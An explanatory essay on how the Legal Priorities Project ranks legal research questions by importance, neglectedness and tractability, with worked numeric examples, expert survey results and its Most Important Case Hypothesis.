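# The Legal Priorities Project's method for choosing which legal questions to research

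## Why rank legal research questions at all?

Legal priorities research is an approach to legal scholarship in which scholars choose questions by the effect they expect the answers to have on the world's most pressing problems. Researchers from Harvard University founded a nonprofit, the Legal Priorities Project (now the Institute for Law & AI), to establish the approach as a field. In January 2021 the project published a research agenda with ten authors.

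Legal scholars who are free to choose a topic are usually guided by some mixture of personal interest, recent precedent and the taste of the journals. Practising lawyers choose causes in much the same way. *Existential Advocacy* (Bliss, 2024), an ethnography of the Legal Priorities Project, draws on earlier research to explain that lawyers come to causes through identity, values, ideology and the resources and opportunities available to them. Those routes have produced successful civil rights campaigns, but a lawyer who starts from a favoured cause may never ask whether another one would have done more good. The Legal Priorities Project proposes that scholars first ask where extra work would help most, and only then what law could contribute. Bliss describes this starting point as "cause neutrality", an openness to working on any issue.

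The reason to bother is opportunity cost. Jin, Chauhan and colleagues (2021), in *How Good Is NLP?*, carry the same reasoning over to research on language technology, and they write the cost of working on a topic *t* as a difference between two gains:

Cost(*t*) = ΔI(*t\**) − ΔI(*t*)

Here ΔI(*t*) is the social impact that a particular researcher would add by putting one more unit of effort into *t*, and *t\** is the topic within the researcher's abilities where that added impact would be largest. On this view, writing a sound, publishable and mildly useful article can still mean forgoing a lot of impact, because its author could have written a much more useful one.

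### From a student group to an agenda

The idea for the Legal Priorities Project came out of an effective altruism group at Harvard Law School in autumn 2018. Effective altruism is a movement and research programme that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good with limited resources. Christoph Winter, a law professor at ITAM in Mexico, founded the project with Cullen O'Keefe, Eric Martínez and Jonas Schuett, and led it. By August 2020, when it introduced itself on the movement's online forum, the project had raised two rounds of funding from the donor Ben Delo, hosted a seminar at Harvard Law School and run its first summer fellowship.

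The founders divided their work into meta-level research, to identify which problems legal scholars should work on, and object-level research on those problems. Comparing what lawyers could contribute to pandemic prevention and to climate policy would be meta-level work, while an article on who should pay for a laboratory accident would be object-level. The founders saw both levels as part of global priorities research, a field between philosophy and economics in which researchers compare the world's problems.

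The project also said that its approach was influenced by longtermism, the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. This led it to four areas: the governance of advanced AI, risks from synthetic biology, extreme risks from climate change, and the design of institutions and their decision-making. When a reader of the launch post asked about nuclear war, the project answered that it was considering the subject but wanted areas that were relevant, neglected and tractable all at once, and that nuclear security might be less neglected than the others.

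*Legal Priorities Research*, the agenda by Winter, Schuett and colleagues, followed five months later. The first part argues for setting priorities in legal research and explains the agenda's philosophical foundations and method. The second covers four focus areas (artificial intelligence, synthetic biology, institutional design and meta-research), with promising projects and a guide to the literature for each. The third discusses space governance and animal law as candidates for later work.

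Meta-research thus replaced climate change from the launch list. The announcement of the agenda does not explain the change. Crowding is a plausible reason. Jin and colleagues collect estimates from the mid-2010s that put yearly spending at more than $300 billion on climate change, about $1 billion on pandemic prevention and about $10 million on AI safety research. The announcement also does not rank the four areas selected.

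### Three factors and their product

The words "relevant, neglected and tractable" in the reply about nuclear war come from a standard tool of effective altruism. Importance is how much good solving a problem would do. Neglectedness is how little work the problem now gets, and tractability is how far extra work would advance it. According to the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site, Holden Karnofsky developed the framework around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, a philanthropic project that later became Open Philanthropy, and Owen Cotton-Barratt gave it a quantitative form in late 2014. In that form each factor is a ratio:

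- importance = good done ÷ share of the problem solved
- tractability = share of the problem solved ÷ proportional increase in resources
- neglectedness = proportional increase in resources ÷ extra unit of resources

When the three are multiplied, "share of the problem solved" appears once below the line and once above it, and so does "proportional increase in resources". Both cancel:

importance × tractability × neglectedness = good done ÷ extra unit of resources

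The right-hand side is what a scholar wants to know, which is how much good one more researcher, or one more year of work, would do. Nobody can observe this directly, so the method splits it into parts that people can at least estimate.

Suppose that solving a legal problem completely would do 1,000 units of good, that ten researchers work on it now, and that doubling their number would solve 5% of it. Importance is then 10 units of good per percentage point solved, and tractability is 0.05 percentage points for each 1% increase in effort. Adding one researcher to the ten increases effort by 10%, so the extra researcher does 10 × 0.05 × 10, or 5 units of good. If 1,000 people already worked on the problem, one more would increase effort by only 0.1% and do 0.05 units of good, a hundredth as much. The difference is this large because the example assumes that doubling the number of researchers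 solves 5% of the problem in either case. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, argues in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* that such diminishing returns are normal because people take the best opportunities first.

The real inputs are far rougher than these. 80,000 Hours scores each factor on a logarithmic scale, where two points stand for a factor of ten, and adds up the scores. Its staff are reasonably confident in a comparison when the totals differ by at least four points, or a factor of a hundred, and treat a gap of three or less as a close call.

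Several of their cautions apply to law. Narrow problems tend to score better than broad ones, so "liability for escaped pathogens" will look better than "biosecurity law" partly because it is more narrowly defined. Neglect is a good sign only where others have stayed away for bad reasons. If lawyers avoid a question because law can't do much about it, its neglect is no reason to research it. Tractability, usually the hardest factor to score, can mislead on very large problems. *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs*, a post about such back-of-the-envelope estimates, gives the example of allocating resources in space. The stakes may be enormous and few people may be working on the problem, yet doubling investment today might solve only a trivial portion of it, because so little of it can be worked on now.

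### The case for ranking within law

Winter and colleagues apply two of these factors to setting priorities in legal research, which they argue is itself "both important and neglected".

Ranking legal research questions is important only if legal scholarship can change what happens outside universities and some questions matter much more than others. *Legal scholarship*, a call for participants from The Unjournal, a group that arranges public evaluations of research, gives a famous example of such change. Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis first articulated a right to privacy in an 1890 article, which judges have since cited in major decisions. These include *Griswold v. Connecticut* (1965), in which the US Supreme Court held that states could not forbid married couples to use contraception. The example shows how much influence a single article can have, but it was chosen in hindsight because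 it succeeded, and the seventy-five years between article and judgment suggest that the effect would have been hard to forecast in 1890.

The best support for the second claim comes from outside law. 80,000 Hours holds that the choice of problem may be the biggest factor in how much good a career does, and its scores imply that some problems are 10,000 times more effective to work on than others. Its staff do not believe the differences are that large. A very high score may contain a mistake, and work that looks unimportant today can turn out to be unexpectedly useful. But the argument for ranking holds even if the differences are much smaller. If they were only tenfold, a scholar who moved from a poor question to a good one would do more good in one year than in nine years on the old one.

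The claim of neglect covers two easily confused claims, the first of which is that legal scholars neglect particular subjects. Winter and colleagues, cited by Bliss, observe that legal scholars have paid little attention to existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of permanently destroying humanity's long-term potential. Exceptions include Richard Posner and Cass Sunstein, whom Bliss describes as the two most cited scholars in American legal academia. Both have written books on large catastrophes, though neither connects the work to the literature on existential risk.

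The other claim is that lawyers neglect setting priorities. Bliss cites a 2008 study by the legal scholar Deborah Rhode, who found that only 14% of public-interest law organisations went through extensive formal processes when making decisions. This offers some support for the claim, but Rhode studied organisations, many of which answer to clients and funders. A tenured professor answers to fewer people and could adopt a method for choosing questions right away. Few have done so, perhaps because they have never considered it or because they distrust the estimates.

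The authors' phrase leaves out tractability. For meta-research, tractability would mean the chance that better comparisons change what scholars write, and scholars who prize the freedom to follow their own curiosity could be hard to persuade. A ranking would not send everyone to the top item. 80,000 Hours advises large groups to spread out over several problems, with each member looking for a comparative advantage, so the practical question for a field like law is which way its overall allocation should shift.

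### Which steps depend on longtermism

In *Christoph Winter on the Legal Priorities Project* (2021), an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, Winter argues that legal scholars should prioritise among possible questions, ideally from first principles and evidence. The founders were open about their longtermism, and the project concentrates on future generations, but Winter says that "prioritization itself does not require that". In his view, other people can rank questions differently, provided they are explicit about how and why they do it and what they assume.

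Winter is clearly right about the early steps. Anyone who thinks that some answers do more good than others, and that research time is scarce, has a reason to compare questions. The arithmetic is also neutral, because the units cancel however "good" is defined. 80,000 Hours takes a longtermist view in its own scoring but invites readers with other values to use a different definition of scale.

The scores change with the values of the person ranking. In the 80,000 Hours rubric, ending extreme poverty scores 14 for scale and eliminating the risk of both nuclear war and pandemics scores 16, which makes the second ten times as important. That gap depends on how one weighs extinction risk against years of healthy life, and 80,000 Hours calls such trade-offs extremely uncertain. Neglectedness also depends on values. Someone who cares about future people much more than the average person does will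 find that society has left most of the work on their behalf undone, a larger gap than someone with average concern would see.

Legal priorities research also requires effective altruism's impartiality between causes and places. Winter told Hear This Idea that the field looks for the biggest problems in the world and uses law as the means to address them, rather than looking for the biggest problems within law. A scholar could reject that approach without disputing any claim about the distant future, by holding that legal academics owe their first duty to the courts and citizens of their own country.

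Once the scope is global, the same reasoning applies to the choice of legal means. Winter was inclined to look harder at courts than at legislatures, partly because future generations have no vote and partly because everyone else working on the long term was already addressing legislators. The second reason is an argument from neglectedness, which Winter offered as an open question. Winter also thought people were too quick to call for new rules on new technology before checking what existing law covers. Existing law may apply to autonomous driving, for instance, even if no statute specifically addresses it. In terms of the three factors, people who skip this check risk overstating how much of the problem is left to solve.

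The argument depends on longtermism mainly when it moves to particular focus areas, and even there it has other support. Bliss observed fifty-nine of the project's meetings and later joined its strategy discussions, so the account is sympathetic, but it records reasons that a non-longtermist could accept. An existential catastrophe would kill people alive now or ruin their lives, and much of the work to prevent one would also make smaller, likelier disasters less probable. Bliss also notes that the agenda grounds the protection of future generations mainly in utilitarianism but also draws on duty-based and virtue ethics. A list drawn up for the present generation alone could probably still include AI and synthetic biology, though space governance would be harder to defend.

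Jin and colleagues apply the method to other goals. They use the same three factors but take their priorities from the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals: poverty, hunger, health, education, equality, clean water and clean energy. They compared that list with the 89 papers with a social purpose at a leading language-technology conference in 2020. Most of the papers dealt with the interpretability of models, misinformation or healthcare, and hunger and extreme poverty got little attention. The framework can therefore be used without longtermism, but the priorities came from the UN's goals rather than from the framework, and Jin and colleagues say that the terms in their formulas are "not directly calculable".

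The Legal Priorities Project argues that where the possible impact is extremely large, even a very small chance of success justifies considerable effort. Its example is preventing human extinction, whose value it puts "near positive infinity". When importance is that high, the other two factors hardly affect the ranking. A scholar who gives weight only to people alive today would assign a very large but finite value to preventing extinction, and would then have to ask how likely a law review article is to affect the risk.

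## How does the agenda choose among legal questions?

In the first part of their agenda, Winter and colleagues describe a method for deciding which problems legal scholars should work on and how to tackle them. Bliss watched the project's staff make both decisions. They chose a problem by debating moral principles and then comparing causes on importance, neglectedness and tractability. They decided how to tackle it by working backwards from the outcome they wanted.

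*Understanding and evaluating EA's cause prioritisation*, a post on effective altruism's online forum, describes a similar sequence in the wider movement. People compare problems on the three factors, then estimate what particular solutions to the highest-ranked problems would achieve for their cost. Legal research doesn't fit this sequence neatly. Whether scholars should try to influence judges or ministries, for example, is a choice that falls between picking a world problem and picking a particular solution, and the agenda's meta-research questions mostly concern choices of this kind.

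### What counts as important enough

The authors developed their criteria to cope with uncertainty about both values and facts. The National Academies' *Charting a Responsible Future in AI and Biosecurity* (2023), a briefing packet for a webinar, reprints the agenda's introduction and its chapters on AI and synthetic biology. In the AI chapter the authors look for legal projects that bear on outcomes of enormous size, which they sort into types:

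- An existential risk need not involve extinction. The authors include a surveillance state that locks in very low welfare for good.
- A suffering risk threatens to cause vastly more suffering than has existed on Earth so far.
- A pleasure risk threatens to prevent pleasure on the same scale.
- A risk factor, such as an arms race, makes one of these outcomes more likely.

These definitions bring in questions that few people would connect with the fate of humanity, such as how corporate profits are distributed. According to the agenda, AI could create astronomical wealth, a few companies may capture it by default, and the initial distribution may be hard to change later. Humanity could then lose much of its potential for good, which makes this a pleasure risk. The agenda therefore includes work on the "windfall clause", a voluntary but binding agreement under which AI companies would donate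 a meaningful share of any historically unprecedented profits.

The authors also value projects that make later research possible. For example, they propose surveying legal scholars about the long-term implications of AI, because it is unclear what those scholars think and their answers could lead to further research.

These criteria are so broad that many legal questions meet them. The AI chapter alone covers topics from extortion law to intellectual property, so a scholar with one year for research still has to choose among them.

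### Sorting without scores

The AI chapter offers little help in choosing among legal questions. It calls four areas "particularly promising" (existential risks, suffering risks, sharing the benefits of AI, and meta-research) but does not score or rank the projects. It does discuss the three factors qualitatively. On importance, it cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 10% chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe within a century, but advises against putting much weight on the precise figure. On neglectedness, it reports "surprisingly little" legal research on AI's long-term implications and lists eight works as notable exceptions.

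The agenda gives tractability the least attention. For AI systems that deliberately cause suffering, it suggests broader extortion laws and international treaties, but concedes that it is unclear how else the law could reduce the risk. A strict test of tractability would rank this topic lower. The agenda instead calls for exploratory research. That is reasonable for one or two scholars, since a first paper might show that the law can do more than anyone thought, but the same argument would justify studying almost any hard question.

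The introduction separates main areas from candidates but does not rank them further. Space governance and animal law meet the criteria, but Winter and colleagues want more research before comparing them precisely with the other areas. A reader's comment on the agenda's announcement quotes them calling the choice between incremental and fundamental legal change in animal law "highly uncertain". They doubt that the two strategies exclude each other and expect the best approach to mix them.

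80,000 Hours warns that informal comparisons also risk double counting. A scholar who learns that only eight works exist on a subject may score it as neglected, and then as tractable too because the easy articles are still unwritten. The ratios in the formula prevent this by counting the advantage of arriving early only under neglectedness.

### Working backwards from a goal

Once the project had chosen a problem, its staff drew up a theory of change, an explicit account of the steps from research to a better outcome. Bliss describes an internal map whose end goal was that "humanity's long-term potential is safeguarded". The staff admitted that this goal was far too vague to guide decisions, so they asked what would have to happen first. In one chain on the map, policymakers had to know and value research on existential risk. For that, the project would first need relationships with policymakers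 and affiliates in policy careers, which in turn required relationships with organisations already doing policy work.

The staff also compared each possible action with doing nothing. When they considered commenting on the United Nations' Declaration on Future Generations, they debated at length whether their comments would change anything and what else they could do with the time. An internal report on litigation adds another factor, the chance that a legislature or government will take up the issue anyway. If it probably will, a lawsuit may make little difference even if it succeeds.

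### The meta-research questions

The agenda limits its meta-research to choices that legal researchers face, because other organisations already compare the world's problems. It starts with the level of law, and calls for a framework for deciding whether a given risk needs national, international or comparative work.

The case for international law is that a catastrophe that starts in one country could destroy humanity everywhere, so one lax government could undo the caution of the rest. But states may ignore the agreements they sign. One of Bliss's interviewees called the international health regulations the most advanced in the international system, but said that states did not respect them during Covid. National law can also have effects abroad. A small number of wealthy countries host most AI development, and European Union rules may spread through the "Brussels effect", in which companies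 and governments elsewhere adopt EU standards. A useful framework would need to cover, for each risk, how many countries host the dangerous activity, how easily it could move, and whether other governments copy good rules or compete by weakening their own. Comparative law is an odd item on the list because it is a way of studying legal systems rather than a place to make rules. Its main use here may be to supply evidence for choosing between national and international action.

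The authors also ask whether it is better to improve judges' decisions or the executive's. People in Bliss's study gave reasons on both sides. Judges are used to protecting political minorities and reasoning from abstract values, which might make them receptive to the interests of future generations. But they also look back to precedent and often lack training in probability. As for policymakers, one interviewee said that most people in politics work on a 24-hour cycle and regard a year as the long term. Another guessed that 99.5% of them do not believe humans could go extinct within a century.

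These are the impressions of people already committed to the cause, and the 99.5% does not come from a survey. To answer the question properly, researchers would have to present judges and officials with the same unlikely but enormous risk, measure how much each group changes its decisions, and weigh those changes by what each decision controls. For example, a ministry's licensing rule can bind a whole industry at once, though the next government may repeal it.

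The authors ask which variables should determine the choice between legal actors. Bliss's interviews suggest several, including time horizon, workload and training with numbers. Authority over the risk and the likelihood that someone else will act also matter. A scholar who combines them by adding up scores could recommend a very receptive court that has no jurisdiction over the dangerous activity. Multiplying the scores avoids this, because a zero for authority makes the whole product zero.

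Another question is when to favour work that reaches several branches of government at once. Legal standing for future generations would be broad in this sense, while a lawsuit to enforce safety rules at one laboratory would be narrow. The answer depends on whether one branch can solve the problem alone or several must act together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a scholar has an independent 30% chance of persuading each of three branches. Approaching all three raises the chance of success to about 66% if any one of them is enough, but the chance is below 3% if all three must act. A scholar who divides the same year of work among three branches will also probably persuade each of them less often. An internal project report on litigation nevertheless recommends pairing lawsuits with legislation, research, education and work on public opinion.

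Finally, the authors ask how laws leave lasting effects on people's attitudes. If a law changes what people think is acceptable, it may keep working after repeal or without much enforcement. The project's internal documents list several such indirect effects of litigation: it can convince the public that a problem is urgent, make a movement's ideas seem legitimate, and attract members and money. Even a lost case can have some of these effects. The authors ask about current theories of law and social change, so a literature review would answer their question. Measuring the effect is harder because legislators often pass a law when opinion is already shifting. A researcher would need to follow attitudes for years in places with the law and in similar places without it.

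The AI chapter also considers when to regulate. If people will have better means of governing AI later, preparing now may be wiser than regulating now. The authors ask whether early rules could provoke a backlash, and whether public registers of potentially harmful AI systems would make later regulation easier. They also note that many researchers try to predict AI progress, but few if any try to predict how law will shape AI's development.

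### A worked example

Numbers make the effect of each factor easier to see. The AI chapter raises the questions of how lawmakers should define the scope of AI safety regulation and how well treaties can ban certain uses of AI. All the figures below are invented.

| | Scope of safety rules | Treaty bans |
|---|---|---|
| Importance: units of good per percentage point solved | 20 | 100 |
| Tractability: percentage points solved per 1% more effort | 0.1 | 0.03 |
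| Scholars now | 20 | 50 |
| Neglectedness: increase in effort from one more scholar | 5% | 2% |
| **Good done by one more scholar** | **10** | **6** |
| The same, once 200 scholars work on scope | 1 | 6 |

At first, one more scholar does 10 units of good on the scope question and 6 on treaties, although treaties are five times as important. After the number of scholars working on scope rises tenfold, one more adds only 0.5% to the effort and does 1 unit of good, so another scholar would then do more good on treaties.

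The factors multiply, so a tenfold change in any of them would have changed the result equally. In practice, each factor's effect on the ranking depends on how wrong its estimate could be. A scholar can count colleagues by searching the journals. If the search missed some and 30 people work on scope rather than 20, the result falls to 6.7 and scope still ranks above treaties. If importance is a third of the estimate, the result is 3.3 and treaties rank higher. Tractability is the hardest to estimate, and an error of a factor of ten in either direction is easy to imagine. The result could then be anything from 1 to 100, so with these margins of error, tractability affects the ranking most.

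By the rule of thumb at 80,000 Hours, even the 6-to-1 lead is a close call.

### One scholar and a whole field

Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika, in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), warn that the three factors guide choices at the margin rather than the direction of a whole field. In the example, the next scholar to join the scope question would do 10 units of good, and each later arrival would do less. If tractability stays constant, sending 180 newcomers there would solve about 23% of the problem and do about 460 units of good, an average of 2.6 each. Sending 80 of them to scope and 100 to treaties would do about 650 units. At that point, one more scholar would do 2 units of good on either question, so moving a scholar from one to the other would not increase the total.

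The Legal Priorities Project reports that its research team amounted to 3.6 full-time posts in 2022, so its own researchers could safely judge topics by the value of a little extra work on each. But the agenda also invites the wider legal community to take up its questions. If many readers followed the ranking to the same topic, their combined work would soon make the ranking wrong.

Hendrycks and Mazeika also think people give neglectedness too much weight. It is the easiest factor to count, and a high score on it can hide a low score on another factor. A question might have the same importance as the scope question, a tenth of its tractability and only one scholar working on it. Adding a second scholar would increase the effort by 100%, so the formula gives 20 × 0.01 × 100, or 20 units of good, twice the score for the scope question. That may be right, but if the law can do nothing about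 the question, its true tractability is zero and its score should be zero too.

Published scores at least let readers find such a mistake. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), a research agenda on making machine-learning systems safer, includes a table that rates its problems on importance, neglectedness and tractability. The ratings are only the authors' judgements, but a critic can dispute a single entry and see what follows. Readers of the legal agenda's AI chapter have to guess why one promising project might deserve their time more than another. Even coarse ratings would have helped, as long as the chapter repeated its authors' warning about precise numbers.

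### Why tractability is harder to estimate in law

A machine-learning researcher can often test a method on a standard benchmark and soon learn whether it works, but a legal scholar has no similar test. A legal article does good only if other people act on it. For example, a lawyer may need to cite it, a judge to accept the argument and an agency to enforce the judgment. Someone who gives each of four such steps a 50% chance estimates about a 6% chance of overall success, while someone who gives each step 70% estimates 24%. A modest disagreement about each step therefore becomes a nearly fourfold disagreement about tractability.

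Past cases help less than they would in medicine or engineering. No one has observed an existential catastrophe, so researchers cannot count how often a law prevented one. They must rely on intermediate signs such as a new statute or a favourable judgment, and these can be misleading. The people in Bliss's study knew that courts and governments might never meaningfully enforce new rights for future generations.

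Legal solutions can also do harm. On Bliss's account, a problem is tractable only if people can reduce it without causing harm that cancels the moral gain. One question in the AI chapter is whether closer supervision of AI would violate civil liberties. A scholar could be right that a surveillance law would lower the risk and still overrate the problem's tractability by ignoring the law's effects on everyone under surveillance.

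Political conditions also affect estimates of tractability. Early in Bliss's study, the project's staff considered existential threats from AI highly important and neglected but less tractable than engineered pandemics, for which they had evidence that litigation could help with unsafe laboratories. They later judged AI more tractable because new opportunities for legal and political action had appeared.

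## What evidence is there on which legal interventions matter most?

The simplest way to find out what the law can do about a problem is to ask legal experts. Eric Martínez and Christoph Winter did this in *Protecting Future Generations* (2021), a survey of 516 legal academics at leading universities in the English-speaking world. The project and its affiliates also studied advocates and biosecurity experts, planned an experiment with judges, and proposed tools for estimating how a law would perform in a catastrophe.

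### What legal academics think the law can do

Nearly nine in ten respondents were professors, according to a summary on the EA Forum, and about four in five were at least somewhat liberal. Only 9.3% came from Asia and 5.2% from Africa, which is a weakness in a global survey because respondents in Asia answered some questions differently. Otherwise the results were mostly consistent across demographic groups.

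*Is Legal Longtermism Common Sense?* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) describes how Martínez and Winter asked respondents to rate, from 0 to 100, how much their country's legal system protects the welfare of various groups and how much it should. The groups included living people, people in the near and far future, animals, the environment and AI. The academics who responded wanted people in the far future to have roughly two and a half to three times as much protection as they thought the law now gives them, a wider gap than for any other group. But they still wanted more protection for living people than for people in the far future. Their ideal for the far future only matched the protection they thought living people already have, and they wanted that protection to increase too.

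A parallel survey of more than 1,000 American adults found the same pattern among both liberals and conservatives. In *The Intuitive Appeal of Legal Protection for Future Generations*, Martínez and Winter (2023) conclude from these studies that experts and laypeople widely believe that law can and should do much more for the long-term future. But respondents could give every group a score of 100, so the scores show that people think the law falls short but don't measure what they would give up to improve it.

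The academics' answers about feasibility bear more directly on tractability:

| Claim | Legal academics who agreed |
|---|---|
| Law can feasibly and predictably influence the future more than 100 years from now | 74.5% |
| Law can do so more than 1,000 years from now | 40.9% |
| Legal methods are among the most predictable and feasible ways to help people a century or more away | about 73% |
| Law can help with risks from climate change | 84% |
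| Law can help with risks from AI | 56% |

Respondents had most confidence in environmental and constitutional law, though at least half thought each area in the survey could help. Among constitutional mechanisms, they favoured spending 1% of GDP on protection against existential risks and giving future generations explicit standing (the right to bring a case). They rated these only slightly above the alternatives, such as a commission for future generations.

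These percentages measure how many people think the law can help, not how much it can help. If all 516 academics agreed that a climate statute would reduce the danger by a hundredth of one per cent, the table would show 100%. Putting 84 and 56 into the three-factor formula as the tractability of climate law and AI law would therefore be a mistake. Familiarity may also explain part of the gap. The Environmental Law Institute notes that people commonly associate climate change and environmental law with future generations. Lawyers have also had decades to develop environmental law, which makes it less neglected and may also make it look promising.

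Some answers also depended on how the question was asked. Only 40.9% agreed that the law can predictably influence the world a thousand years from now, yet 55% thought environmental law had some hope of protecting people living then. The EA Forum summary suggests that academics underestimate the law when the question is abstract. They may equally have overestimated environmental law because they associate it with the future, and the number of respondents varied by question.

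Law professors are best placed to judge whether a legal argument is respectable. More than two-thirds saw some legal basis, at least in some cases, for people living in the next hundred years to sue, and more than half said the same of people living later. This is useful to someone planning a lawsuit, since no country explicitly allows future generations to sue. But law professors have no special knowledge of whether a ministry would obey the judgment, or whether obeying it would make an AI system safer.

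The history of constitutions gives some reason to doubt the academics' confidence in constitutional law. About a third of the constitutions in force mention future generations, usually in connection with the environment, but according to the EA Forum summary, even strong protections go unenforced. Constitutions last about 17 years on average. If each had the same chance of ending in any given year, fewer than one in 300 would survive a century. But a rule can outlive the document that contains it, and ancient Roman law still influences many legal systems.

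A reader of the Verfassungsblog article objected that lawmakers cannot define what would count as failing to secure the future, so they end up with mission statements such as Article 20a of the German constitution. Germany's Constitutional Court had already relied on that article, which dates from 1994, when it struck down parts of a national climate law in March 2021. Bliss calls the decision perhaps the most striking sign that courts will now enforce such provisions. In *Juliana v. United States* (2020), by contrast, an American court dismissed a climate case brought by twenty-one young people because it could not provide the remedy they wanted. The same kind of provision can evidently be useless in one place or decade and powerful in another, and an average of expert opinion will not capture that difference.

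### Lessons from other movements

In *Existential Advocacy*, Bliss compares advocates who work on existential risk with earlier movements for legal change. Bliss observed the project's meetings over five months in 2021 and 2022 and interviewed fifty-three people from more than two dozen organisations in the field.

Scholars have long criticised activist lawyers for trusting too much in courts, a mistake they call the "myth of rights". A court victory can change little in practice or provoke a backlash. Some critics say that civil rights lawyers in the United States made this mistake when they put lawsuits ahead of grassroots organising and legislation. More recently, scholars have recommended "integrated advocacy", in which lawyers coordinate litigation with efforts to pass legislation, shift public opinion and build movements. A leading example is the campaign for same-sex marriage in the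 United States. Campaigners used local legislative campaigns to shift public opinion, which may have helped persuade the Supreme Court to recognise same-sex couples' right to marry in 2015 and the public to support enforcing it.

Effective altruists used to undervalue legal work. One interviewee summed up the old attitude as "litigation is useless, law is useless", and law students were told to take well-paid jobs and donate their earnings. By the time of the study, the movement saw much more value in legal work, and the project's staff had read the literature on integrated advocacy and cited it in their plans.

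The marriage campaign is evidence for working on several branches of government at once, a choice the agenda leaves open. That evidence may not apply to existential risk, because future generations can't vote, testify or tell their neighbours about their lives, as couples who wanted to marry could. Bliss also found that the advocates valued uncertainty and dissent and distrusted group identity and strong emotion, which is nearly the opposite of what social scientists think a mass movement needs. Many feared that a broad campaign would politicise the issue or drift towards smaller, nearer dangers. Researchers at Social Change Lab, a nonprofit that studies movement-building, disagreed and used case studies to strongly recommend new organisations that would stage protests.

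Bliss's study records how advocates chose their strategies, not what the strategies achieved, so it cannot settle that dispute. Ethnographers build theories from what they observe and do not usually test them. The evidence that integrated advocacy works comes from other fields. Scholars chose the marriage campaign as an example after it had succeeded, a weakness it shares with the 1890 article on privacy.

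### Starting from the danger

Laurens Prins, head of legal strategies at the Legal Priorities Project, started from biological risk and worked back to the law. According to the project's report on 2022, interviews with biosecurity experts produced lists of risk factors, of ten intermediate objectives that could address them, and of the actors whose help would be needed. Prins then asked experts in science, public health, pharmaceuticals, law, policy and grantmaking, through a survey, to prioritise the items by their potential to reduce biological risk.

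The lists follow the steps of a theory of change. For instance, the risk factor might be a leak from a laboratory, the objective might be better containment, and the actor might be the agency that licenses laboratories. The experts had to compare options, so unlike the legal academics, they could not approve of everything. They also have knowledge that the legal academics lack, such as a virologist's knowledge of laboratory accidents.

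A virologist may not know what a court or ministry has the power to do, so Prins still had to work out which legal interventions would serve the experts' priorities. Ranking actors and objectives separately can also hide the best combination of the two. If the experts ranked national legislatures first among the actors and the screening of DNA orders first among the objectives, a health agency that can already require screening might still be a better target than a legislature that would need three years to pass a bill. And an objective that the interviewees overlooked was unlikely to rank first in the survey.

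Prins wrote up the findings for internal use. The project's report on 2022 gives neither the number of experts nor their rankings, so other researchers can learn only the method from it.

### The same cases under different laws

Martínez, Winter and Piotr Bystranowski planned to observe legal decisions rather than survey opinions about what the law can do. Real judges would decide cases involving catastrophic risks to humanity from pandemics, AI and climate change. Each group of judges would receive the same cases but apply a different law. If judges are randomly assigned to groups, a large difference between the groups' decisions probably comes from the laws.

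The researchers wanted to learn which laws reduce catastrophic risk most, and how likely judges are to intervene in executive action when a catastrophe threatens. An answer to the second question would help settle the agenda's question of whether to focus on judges or the executive.

The experiment would need many judges. If 45% of judges halted a dangerous research programme under one law and 30% did so under another, the difference of 15 percentage points would have a margin of error of about 13 points with 100 judges in each group. With 30 in each group, the margin would be about 24 points, and the researchers could not tell whether the laws had different effects. The report on 2022 does not include a recruitment target.

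Even a large experiment would test only one step in how a law makes the world safer. A judge in an experiment reads a hypothetical case without hearing opposing lawyers or facing an appeal, and no laboratory has to comply with the ruling. A law may also do most of its good by changing what companies do before anyone sues them.

The project listed the experiments as ongoing in its report on 2022. According to Bliss, a study of how judges may interpret legal arguments about existential risk was still forthcoming in 2024. This is probably the same work.

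### The Most Important Case Hypothesis

The Legal Priorities Project's Most Important Case Hypothesis holds that most of a law's net effect on society may depend on how well it deals with a few extremely important cases, rather than on how well it suits cases on average. A "case" here means any situation the law affects, whether or not it reaches a court. The project proposes this hypothesis as an alternative to taking a simple average of a law's results across test scenarios, which treats every scenario as equally important.

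The idea is meant to simplify cost-benefit analysis, which many governments use to evaluate laws. The project argues that if a law affects the probability of an existential catastrophe, that effect tends to outweigh the law's other effects, so analysts can concentrate on it.

A calculation with invented figures shows how this can reverse a ranking. Suppose a country expects 1,000 ordinary laboratory accidents over the next decade, each causing 1 unit of harm. It also faces a 1% chance of an extreme release that would cause 1,000,000 units. Its legislature can pass one of two laws.

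| | Law A | Law B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harm prevented | 20% of 1,000 = 200 | 5% of 1,000 = 50 |
| Chance of the extreme release | stays at 1% | falls to 0.9% |
| Expected extreme harm prevented | 0 | 0.1% of 1,000,000 = 1,000 |
| **Total harm prevented** | **200** | **1,050** |

Law A works four times as well as Law B in ordinary accidents, which are almost all of the cases, so its average performance is much better. But Law B prevents about five times as much harm in total.

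The result depends on a tiny change in probability. If law B lowered the chance of the extreme release only to 0.99%, its total would be 150 and law A would rank higher. The result also depends on how much weight the analyst gives to later harm. If the extreme release would happen in fifty years rather than in the next decade, an analyst who discounts future harm by 3% a year would still prefer law B, by 278 to 200. At 7% a year, law B's total would fall to 84 and law A would rank higher. The project had in mind a longtermist form of cost-benefit analysis, which does not use the traditional discount rates. It also cites Thornley and Shulman (2023), who argue that advocates should use the traditional form when they make their case to governments.

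The project calls its definition tentative and warns that the hypothesis "may fail entirely". It could fail if ordinary and extreme cases are connected. For example, an agency that handles laboratory accidents every week may be the only one capable of stopping an extreme release. Law A would then reduce the larger risk too, and the zero in the table would be wrong. The analyst may also have picked the wrong scenario, and a law written for a laboratory leak may do nothing about a deliberate attack.

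### Forecasts and draft wording

The project wanted to work with forecasters to estimate figures like the 0.9% in the table. The forecasters would predict how a proposed law would change the probability of a specific scenario. The project hoped these methods would let it assess proposals quickly when a government suddenly became interested in a risk, but it expected some early approaches to fail.

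Forecasters improve by comparing their predictions with what happens, which they cannot do for an existential catastrophe. Small probabilities are hard to check even for events that recur. To distinguish a 1% frequency under one law from a 0.9% frequency under another, a researcher would need roughly 100,000 observations under each. Researchers could more easily score forecasts of nearer events, such as whether an agency will use a new power to close a laboratory within three years. Forecasters must also separate the effect of a law from the effect of the character of the government that passes it. A cautious government is more likely to adopt a strict law and more likely to avoid accidents without one, so the risk could be lower where the law exists even if the law does nothing.

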